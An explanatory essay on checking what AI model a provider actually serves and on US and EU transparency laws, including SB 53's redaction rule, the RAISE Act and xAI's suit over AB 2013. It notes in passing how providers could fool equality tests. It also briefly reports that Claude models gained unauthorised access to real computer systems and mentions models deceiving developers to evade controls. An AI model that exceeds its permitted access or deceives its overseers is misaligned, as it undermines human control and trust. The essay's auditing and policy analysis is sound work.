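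A hash also covers only the files that went into it, so a provider that leaves out the system instructions can change them without changing the hash. If the provider publishes a separate hash of a short instruction, someone might guess the wording and confirm it by hashing the guess, so the provider should add some random text to the instruction before hashing it. The hash also doesn't show how important a change is, since a trivial edit and a complete replacement both produce a new hash.

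### Testing the answers

Customers can look for changes without any help from the provider by keeping a fixed set of prompts and sending them again later. Suppose a developer's software needs answers in a particular format. The developer sends 500 prompts before a suspected update, and 480 of the answers (96%) have the right format. Afterwards, 460 do (92%). To see whether chance could easily explain this, the developer can combine the two results, which gives an overall rate of 94%, and calculate:

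z = (0.96 − 0.92) / √(0.94 × 0.06 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 2.7

If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur by chance a little less than 1% of the time. With the same percentages but only 100 prompts, z would be about 1.2, and the developer would have little reason to suspect a change.

This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but they come from the same prompts, so it would be better to count how many prompts went from success to failure and how many from failure to success. With these totals, that method gives a z between about 2.6 and 4.5, depending on how many prompts changed. The developer should also be careful about testing too often, since someone who ran this test every day for a year and investigated every result this extreme could expect about three false alarms.

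Users can detect a real change in a model's output without knowing what caused it. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* describes a comparison of GPT-4 versions from March and June 2023. The researchers first found that the later version's code was less likely to run, but the code performed better once they corrected some superficial formatting. The change is still a problem for a developer whose software breaks on the extra formatting, but it doesn't mean that the model has become worse at programming.

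Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a more general test that doesn't require anyone to mark answers as right or wrong. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a trusted copy of the model and from the service. A computer then compares pairs of answers position by position and counts the matches. If the same model wrote both sets, an answer should resemble answers from the other set about as much as it resembles answers from its own. The test measures the difference like this:

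difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

To judge whether the result is unusually large, the tester can shuffle the two sets together many times and repeat the calculation each time. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included lower precision and a hidden watermark in the text. The test was much less likely to detect a drop in precision from 32 to 16 bits.

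Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One of Perplexity's was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. All of Together AI's versions passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

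A failed test doesn't prove that a provider cheated, because different software can produce different answers from the same weights (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). The paper also found the test easy to defeat. When a simulated provider sent 20% of requests to a lower-precision copy and the rest to the real model, the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, it usually failed to detect the lower-precision copy even when that copy answered every request. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

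Passing the test is therefore weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same method on three unofficial resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 answers differed detectably from the official version's. According to the paper, a pass applies only to the samples tested and doesn't certify the service. A newer test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) is also meant to estimate what share of requests a reseller has sent to a substitute model.

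All of these methods need a trusted reference to compare against. For an open model, that can be the published weights, and for a reseller it can be the official service. An outsider who wants to check OpenAI or Anthropic directly has only earlier outputs from the company's own service. Comparing against those can reveal a change since last month, but it can't show that last month's model was the one described in the system card.

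### Watching for changes every hour

Some services return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). These numbers contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Comparing the average log probabilities from two periods could reveal changes as small as a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

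The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (addresses to which software sends requests) at ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Companies that mainly host such models ran about four-fifths of the endpoints, so this doesn't necessarily mean that open models change more often. The researchers found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is decent evidence that those models stayed the same during that period, although a new safety classifier might not affect a reply to the letter "x".

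When Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without the companies' help, the researchers couldn't tell a new model from a change in the servers. One change they detected, at a host called Chutes, was probably only in how the service converted the model's output into text.

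Most services can't be monitored this way, because only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Providers have a reason to limit access to them, as the attack by Carlini and colleagues showed. A provider could compromise by returning log probabilities only for a few fixed test prompts. This would give monitors less data and might make cheating easier, but it would also give much less information to anyone trying to copy the model.

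### Attested hardware

A stronger check uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the computer's operator can't secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates hashes of the software and model loaded into this area when the server starts, then signs them with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. If they match, the customer has good evidence of what is running without needing to see the weights.

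Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, the protected version processed about 3% less text per second and took about 16% longer to begin each answer. That seems acceptable for many services, though a small model on one chip is an easier case than a frontier model spread over many. Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are still too slow. Chauvin and colleagues cite a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

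Attestation requires the provider's cooperation. The provider has to install the right hardware, publish the hashes and let someone inspect the software that runs the model, because a matching hash proves very little if nobody knows what the program does. A company such as Anthropic, which runs its models on chips from three manufacturers, would need a comparable arrangement for each. Customers would then have to trust the manufacturers instead of the provider.

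If the protected area contains the model but not the router, an accurate attestation for one server doesn't show that a particular request went there. The customer also needs a secure connection to the protected area or a signed record that links the answer to that area. Attestation can't show that the model is safe. The safety report would have to give the same hash as the attestation to show that both refer to the same model.

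### Contracts that restrict testing

A customer able to run these tests may not have permission to do so. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Cohere explicitly prohibits it, even though it had the highest score on the Scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them. Together AI, the host that was most open about precision, also prohibits benchmarking.

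The count of six is somewhat harsh, because a ban on building a competing model doesn't obviously stop a university from measuring the provider's model. A cautious lawyer might still advise against it, and companies do enforce these clauses. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

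Providers have some reason to limit bulk testing. Thousands of automated questions can look like distillation, and a rival could publish a misleading comparison. Providers could address the first problem with rate limits and the second by publishing a reply. A general ban also blocks people who only want to check whether last month's results still hold.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who test services in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Barring commercial purposes could exclude the developers who depend most on a service, such as a company checking whether an update has broken its own product. Testers should be allowed to give notice after they have collected the answers, because a provider that learns about a test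 beforehand could recognise the questions and answer them with the model it is supposed to be serving.

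## California's frontier AI law and its redaction rule

Outside tests can show that a model has changed, but not what its developer learned about its dangers before releasing it. Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the most advanced models to publish some of this information. The law lets them redact sensitive passages and decide which passages qualify.

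### Who has to comply

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including fine-tuning and other later training. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with a trillion active parameters would pass this threshold after training on roughly 17 trillion tokens. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model. A large frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

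The law imposes no duties on a company that only rents a model, like the tenant's housing advice website. It covers catastrophic risk, not everyday errors or unannounced fallbacks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

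Outsiders can't always tell whether a developer has passed the law's threshold for training computation, because companies such as Google keep that figure secret. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the definitions cover.

### What the public sees and what only the state sees

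| Document | Who produces it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Basic report on each new model: release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, a way to contact the developer | All frontier developers | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Summaries of the model's catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers, as part of the same report | Everyone, apart from redactions |
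| Reports of critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other parts of government |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's own internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Staff of that office who need to know |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its protection of unreleased model weights. The developer must review the framework every year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

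A developer must report on a model by the time it releases the model or a "substantially modified" version of it. A system card counts as the report if it contains the required information. The developer's own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the law doesn't specify whether an update like OpenAI's April 2025 change to GPT-4o would need a new report.

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows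 a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers send the state summaries of internal-use risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before releasing it, and some models are never released.

Californians can normally request documents that the state holds. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports because, according to the legislature, they may contain information that could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is true of some passages, but the exemption covers whole reports, including any harmless parts. From January 2027, the emergency office must give the legislature and governor an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies. With so few frontier developers, the office may have to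 keep this summary very vague.

### How the redaction rule works

A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

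Suppose a developer's framework describes a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could publish the test's purpose and the score that triggers extra safeguards, but black out the questions and label the gap "test questions, withheld to protect public safety". Readers would know roughly what was missing, and few would want it published. If the developer also blacked out the score and labeled it "trade secret", readers could no longer tell whether it had followed its own rule.

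The law requires more than Schmalbach's receipt, where a single label is enough. The word "necessary" also sets a real standard, since a developer that could protect a secret by removing one number has no good reason to remove the whole paragraph. But only the developer has to apply this standard. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send the unredacted text to the state, and it contains no procedure for a reader or an official to challenge a redaction.

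The redaction rule covers only documents that developers publish, so it doesn't let them black out passages in what they send to the emergency office. This may not add much disclosure, because the internal-use documents they send are summaries they write themselves.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), SB 1047 would have made redacted versions of developers' records available to the public and the Attorney General, and let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. It would also have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers would also have needed a way to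 shut a model down completely before they began to train it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a group to advise the state.

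*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose what they know and others can check it. The report drew on cases where companies had known more than they admitted. ExxonMobil's researchers, for instance, had forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly presented such forecasts as uncertain.

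The report separates what to disclose from who should see it. Bommasani and colleagues would often prioritize the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have limited resources. Where public disclosure isn't suitable, a government agency or a certified auditor could receive the information instead.

Applying this to trade secrets, they argue that a company loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and risks little by giving more sensitive commercial information to the government, as long as the government keeps it secure. They also doubt that every disclosure reduces security or competitive advantage. They think AI companies' practices are so immature that the companies could be considerably more transparent before giving up much of either.

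SB 53 adopted much of what the report recommended, including public safety documents, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but less of what it recommended on outside checks. An earlier version of the bill required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the Assembly committee's earlier analysis. Amendments in September 2025 removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made assessments of internal use confidential. SB 53 also lacks the legal protection the report suggested for independent researchers who test models.

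### What Anthropic and startup investors wanted

In July 2025, while the California bill was under discussion, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a law that would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a system card, both subject to redaction. Each developer would certify that it was following its framework, and lying about this would be illegal. Anthropic wanted the requirements to stay flexible because methods of testing models become outdated within months.

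Anthropic's proposed transparency framework would have allowed more redaction than SB 53 does. Companies could have withheld confidential business information as well as trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Confidential business information is a much looser category, since a company can mark almost any document confidential.

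Anthropic later supported SB 53. It told the Assembly that the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did, and would prevent competition from pushing them to disclose less. The second point is good because a company can drop a voluntary policy when a rival gains from secrecy. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in a law that required little new of it and bound its competitors. It argued that the bill's disclosure requirements put "trust but verify" into effect, but the bill provided little verification because it did not require audits.

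The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted a much shorter list. In *AI Model Facts*, Perault argued that startups can't afford the lawyers and compliance staff that large companies use to prepare disclosures, and that requiring companies to predict risks violates free speech. He proposed a fact sheet listing a model's training data cutoff, release date and supported languages, where the company is based, links to its terms, and perhaps scores on well-established benchmarks.

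His concern about cost applies somewhat to wider transparency laws, but much less to SB 53. A startup is unlikely to have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, and one that had would need to publish only the basic report unless its revenue exceeded $500 million. That report closely resembles Perault's fact sheet. Perault would also require an update whenever the developer knows a material component has changed, which would help customers who use moving aliases more than anything in SB 53 does. But such a fact sheet contains hardly anything worth redacting and very little that would help anyone judge a catastrophic risk.

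Three industry groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, criticized the redaction rule. They argued that developers should not be required to provide information containing trade secrets at all, rather than having to justify removing it. This would save work and avoid accidental leaks, but readers would not be able to see where information had been left out.

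By June 2026, Anthropic was asking for more than California required. Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework, written mainly for the federal government, under which an independent evaluator would read the unredacted documents and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. It also suggested judging a redacted risk report by whether the public can reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone who has seen everything.

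The framework would require developers to report stolen model weights even if no one was hurt. Its other categories of reportable incidents are similar to California's. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Neither set of rules would clearly have required a report.

### Hattingh's objection

*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), the most detailed criticism of the redaction rule, appeared two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. It examined similar bills from California, New York, Michigan and Illinois. Hattingh, a doctoral candidate at Yale Law School, accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets and that the law should usually protect them, but objected that the bills would let each company judge its own trade secret claims.

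One danger is that companies will exaggerate what counts as a trade secret. The definition is broad, and often nobody knows whether a particular fact qualifies until a court decides. A company that wants to hide something for another reason, such as embarrassment, can usually argue that it is a trade secret, and the redaction stands if no one can test that argument.

Honest claims can also be a problem. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents a highly efficient safety test, which a competitor could copy once it learned the basic idea. The developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving the public no way to judge whether the test was any good. Stricter checking of claims wouldn't help, because the developer's claim is true.

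The third concern is about later laws. American courts treat trade secrets as property, and a state that destroys their value by forcing publication may have to pay compensation. The owner has a stronger case if it could reasonably expect the information to stay secret. Hattingh fears that by protecting every trade secret now, even one that bears on mass casualties, the states will create this expectation and make it harder to demand more in future. (xAI has since used a property argument against California's separate law on training data.)

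Hattingh proposes two changes. The first, a public-interest exception, would bar a developer from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needed it in order to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact it to protect public safety or national security. The law could also name some things, such as model weights, that developers could always withhold.

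The second is a procedure for contesting redactions:

1. The developer sends the Attorney General its redactions and the reasons for them.
2. The Attorney General checks the reasons against the legal standard.
3. If the Attorney General objects, the developer can defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public.
4. The developer publishes the corrected document.

American regulators already do something similar with hazardous chemicals, where members of the public can also ask the government to challenge a secrecy claim.

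### Replies to Hattingh

A defender of SB 53 could argue that the law is more enforceable than this suggests. A document with unnecessary redactions arguably doesn't comply with the law, and a large developer that fails to publish one that does can face a penalty. The five-year retention rule preserves the evidence for such a case. The law also protects employees responsible for assessing serious risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, and one of them might know that information withheld as a trade secret was not one.

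These protections depend on somebody becoming suspicious. The Attorney General sees the same redacted page as everyone else, and most employees won't risk their careers over one redacted paragraph. Contractors, who often do the testing, were removed from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed.

Another reply is that the published documents are too general to contain many secrets. SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject and to summarize its risk assessments. A developer can usually describe a test without revealing how to reproduce it. If that is right, companies will need few redactions and a review procedure will take little work, so the argument doesn't count against Hattingh's second proposal. It does suggest that the public-interest exception would rarely apply, as Hattingh accepts. To use the exception, a developer would first have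 to find that it could neither rephrase the information safely nor withhold it on any other ground.

Developers' better argument against the exception is that an official's mistake would be permanent, because a court can't make a trade secret secret again once it is public. A good procedure would therefore give the developer time to go to court before publication. Developers might also invest less in new safety tests if rivals could copy them at once. But rivals that copied a better test would make their own models safer, which would hurt the inventor but benefit everyone else.

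It is also unclear who has the skill to review the redactions. A state lawyer may struggle to judge whether a testing method would be new to a competing laboratory. The Michigan and Illinois bills relied on auditors, but Hattingh doubted that auditors chosen by the developer, with much else to check, would examine its redactions closely. Anthropic's 2026 framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the good ones to companies at random, which would partly address this concern. The evaluator still couldn't release a wrongly redacted passage, but a published opinion that the redaction was unjustified would give the Attorney General a reason to ask for the passage.

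Hattingh considers the public-interest exception the more important of the two changes, but there is a stronger case for adopting the procedure first, because it would only make companies prove they are doing what SB 53 already requires. Without the procedure, the exception would do little, since developers would judge for themselves whether the public needed to know.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally gave officials more access. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. A large developer had to publish a redacted copy of its safety protocol and send it to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. It also had to keep the unredacted text for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Under the bill that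 Hattingh examined, both offices could ask to see the unredacted text.

Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the legislature then replaced it with a version much closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) compares the two. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

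| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same |
| Unredacted text | Developer keeps it for five years | The same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Three months, or another schedule agreed with the state |
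| Regulator | Emergency office with limited power to make rules | New office in the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules |
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, up to $3 million for later ones |

New York greatly reduced its maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The shorter deadline should get information to the state sooner, though a report written within 72 hours will often be incomplete. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and pay a share of the new office's costs.

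The most promising difference for redactions is the office's power to make rules "as needed". The office might be able to require fuller justifications, or set up a review like the one Hattingh proposed, without another law. A developer would probably argue that this went beyond what the legislature intended. President Trump has also directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks these two states' laws could be prime targets.

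### The European Union's Code of Practice

European regulators are entitled to see much more of the redacted text. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act directs some disclosures to the public and others to governments and to companies that build on a model. The European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and signing it is voluntary.

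The Code includes a standard documentation form that marks who may receive each item. Companies that build products on a model get what they need to use it properly, such as its intended uses, the kinds of input it accepts and how to integrate it. Only regulators get the figures for training computation and energy use, and they have to ask for them and keep them confidential. Google has refused to publish either figure, but under this arrangement a regulator could check them without giving them to a competitor.

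For the most capable models, a developer that has signed the Code also gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on the model. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. It publishes only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken the developer's safeguards.

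Under the Code, an official can compare the public summary with the full report, which addresses Hattingh's main complaint. The public may receive less than in California, where large developers must publish a framework and risk summaries for every new frontier model. Readers in Europe also have to trust that the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives. A state could combine the two systems by keeping California's public documents and sending the unredacted versions to a regulator.

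### Redactions and enforcement since January 2026

No one outside the developers can say how often they have used California's redaction rule. They don't have to register their redactions with the state, and the annual summaries due from 2027 will cover incidents and whistleblowers, not redactions.

A count of redactions would miss many omissions anyway, because a developer only has to mark a gap if it removes something from a document. It can avoid this by writing a less detailed document. For instance, OpenAI's public account of the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex was only a summary. Readers knew that more existed, but the summary didn't mark where details were missing. Anthropic's test of whether readers could still reach the right conclusion works better here than a rule about redactions, because it applies however the developer left things out.

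The same model led to an early public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity capability. The group read the framework as requiring safeguards for such a model against the model itself acting contrary to its developer's wishes, as well as against misuse by customers.

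OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cybersecurity capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

The dispute shows the value of making developers publish their frameworks. SB 53 prohibits large developers from breaking their own frameworks, and here an outside group could read the promise, compare it with the system card and make a specific accusation without redactions getting in the way. But outsiders couldn't settle how independently the model could work, because the answer depended largely on OpenAI's own tests. The law also gives companies a reason to write vaguer promises, which are harder to break.

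Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53's penalty clause, and no such lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex has come to light. The state doesn't have to answer complaints from the public, so the Midas Project may never learn whether officials rejected its reading of the framework or didn't pursue it. Even a successful case might not deter a large developer, because a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with revenue over $500 million. The clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under it if they fail to publish the basic report the law requires.

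## xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents, but California's training-data law, Assembly Bill 2013, has no such exception. It requires developers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, video or sound) to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok models, sued in December 2025 to stop the state from enforcing the law, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

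### What developers must post

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), lists twelve items that a developer must post on its own website. They cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points and their types
- whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent
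- whether they include personal information, or information about groups of consumers
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which software generates from other data

Developers must post this before they offer Californians a new system or an update that materially changes an existing one. The duty applies to free services, to companies of any size, and to systems released since January 2022. Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal agencies.

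The law requires only a "high-level" summary and allows "general ranges" for the number of data points. An earlier draft, from June 2024, covered every kind of AI and required sample values from the datasets, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that the disclosures could reveal business strategies and that the phrase "but not be limited to" left companies unsure what the state expected. The legislature dropped the sample values but kept the phrase, so a developer can't be certain that answering all twelve items is enough.

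### What xAI wants to keep secret

In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. To show that it guards this information, it describes confidentiality agreements, time limits on employees' access to datasets, and exercises that simulate security breaches.

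xAI argues that the information is valuable, using legal data as an example. Any developer might think of using court websites, but one that also collected briefs from non-public sources might produce a better legal model. A rival that learned about these sources could get the same material. PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* reports that, in its complaint, xAI says OpenAI, its main competitor, would almost certainly acquire any important dataset it found xAI using.

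That is plausible for the name of an obscure archive, but much less so for a statement that a company uses public web pages, which every competitor already assumes. CAIDP supports the law, and its *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from other people. This objection has limited force, because a novel compilation of public material can qualify as a trade secret.

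xAI's claims about cleaning and size depend on how much detail the state wants. A developer has to disclose whether it cleaned the data and for what purpose, but the law doesn't expressly require it to explain the method. As for size, an exact number of tokens could help a rival estimate the size of the model, using the rule of thumb that links parameters, tokens and computation. A range would help much less. If a rival believed that a training run took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, "trillions of tokens" could mean 2 trillion tokens and about 4 trillion active parameters, or 9 trillion tokens and about 900 billion.

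### Whether publication would take xAI's property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. xAI's more ambitious argument is that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets outright, because publishing a secret completely ends its owner's right to keep others from knowing it.

Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case that a company has won with this trade-secret argument. The argument would work only if the summary itself had to contain the secret, not just a clue to it. If xAI had invented a very good way of filtering web pages, for example, it could disclose that it filters them without revealing how.

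xAI's other argument is that the law is a "regulatory taking", meaning a rule that damages property so badly that the state ought to pay for it. Courts weigh the economic harm, the purpose and character of the rule, and whether the owner had a reasonable investment-backed expectation. An owner has such an expectation if it spent money on the property while reasonably relying on the law to protect it.

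The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. As Hattingh explains, Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency had promised not to publish them. A later law allowed publication to protect health or the environment. The court held that this was a taking of the data Monsanto had submitted under that promise, but not of the data it submitted after the new law, when it no longer had the promise.

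A promise of secrecy can therefore limit what a later legislature can do. For example, a state might promise in 2026 to protect the names of datasets, and a developer might buy an archive in 2027 because of that promise. If the state then requires the names to be published in 2030, it may have to compensate the developer for that archive, but probably not for one bought in 2031. Hattingh worries that SB 53's redaction rule could create this kind of expectation of secrecy.

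California never explicitly promised xAI secrecy, as the government had promised Monsanto, but a company may not need such a promise. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that Philip Morris could reasonably expect secrecy because American law had traditionally allowed it. xAI relies on this case and points out that it began developing models in early 2023, nearly a year before AB 2013 was introduced.

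Hattingh replies that American law has an equally old tradition of requiring companies to disclose information. California has disclosure laws for cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, among others. Summaries of AI training data were too new in 2023 for anyone to have a settled expectation about them, and a company entering a young industry should expect regulation to follow.

xAI's dates also help the state more than the company admits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2024. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 that July, so it could hardly have expected secrecy for data it acquired for those models after the signing. Its argument is strongest for Grok-1, which it released in 2023, and for older datasets that it still uses. A developer can avoid the law in future by staying out of California, but it can't go back and withhold a model it has already released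 there.

### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI also argues that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice to stay silent as well as to speak. Courts are most suspicious of laws that require a particular message. Under the test called strict scrutiny, the state must show that such a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly fitted to it. Courts are usually more lenient about commercial speech, which includes factual statements about a product.

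xAI's best precedent is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report on their content-moderation policies. A list of data sources seems closer to a product fact than a company's policy on what people may post. xAI adds that the exemptions for security, aviation and defence favour some viewpoints over others, which is a stretch, since software for flying a plane doesn't express an opinion.

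A more practical argument is that customers care how a model performs, so test results would serve them better than a list of inputs. This is true of many customers, but a photographer can't learn from test results whether a company copies pictures from the web.

Finally, xAI argues that the law is too vague to follow. It doesn't define "dataset", and xAI can't tell whether a summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long. This criticism is fair, but it is in tension with the claim that the law will destroy trade secrets. If a short, general summary is enough, xAI may have nothing to lose by publishing one. In a footnote to its motion, the company acknowledges that it has already posted a summary that reveals no trade secrets. Its real fear is that California will find this summary inadequate and demand more.

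### The state's answer and the rulings so far

California treats the summaries as factual information about products. Its lawyers argue that the summaries help people compare systems and work out where a model's biases might come from (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The lawyers also argue that xAI hasn't identified any trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

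On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he allowed xAI to sue, partly because the state wouldn't rule out enforcing the law against it, but found its property claim too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". On the speech claim, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test than the one xAI wanted.

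Bernal denied the preliminary injunction but wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). That fell short of the likelihood of success that a preliminary injunction requires.

xAI appealed, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. At the Ninth Circuit's hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had published no decision by November 28. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, so the constitutional questions could remain open for some time. Meanwhile, developers still have to post their summaries.

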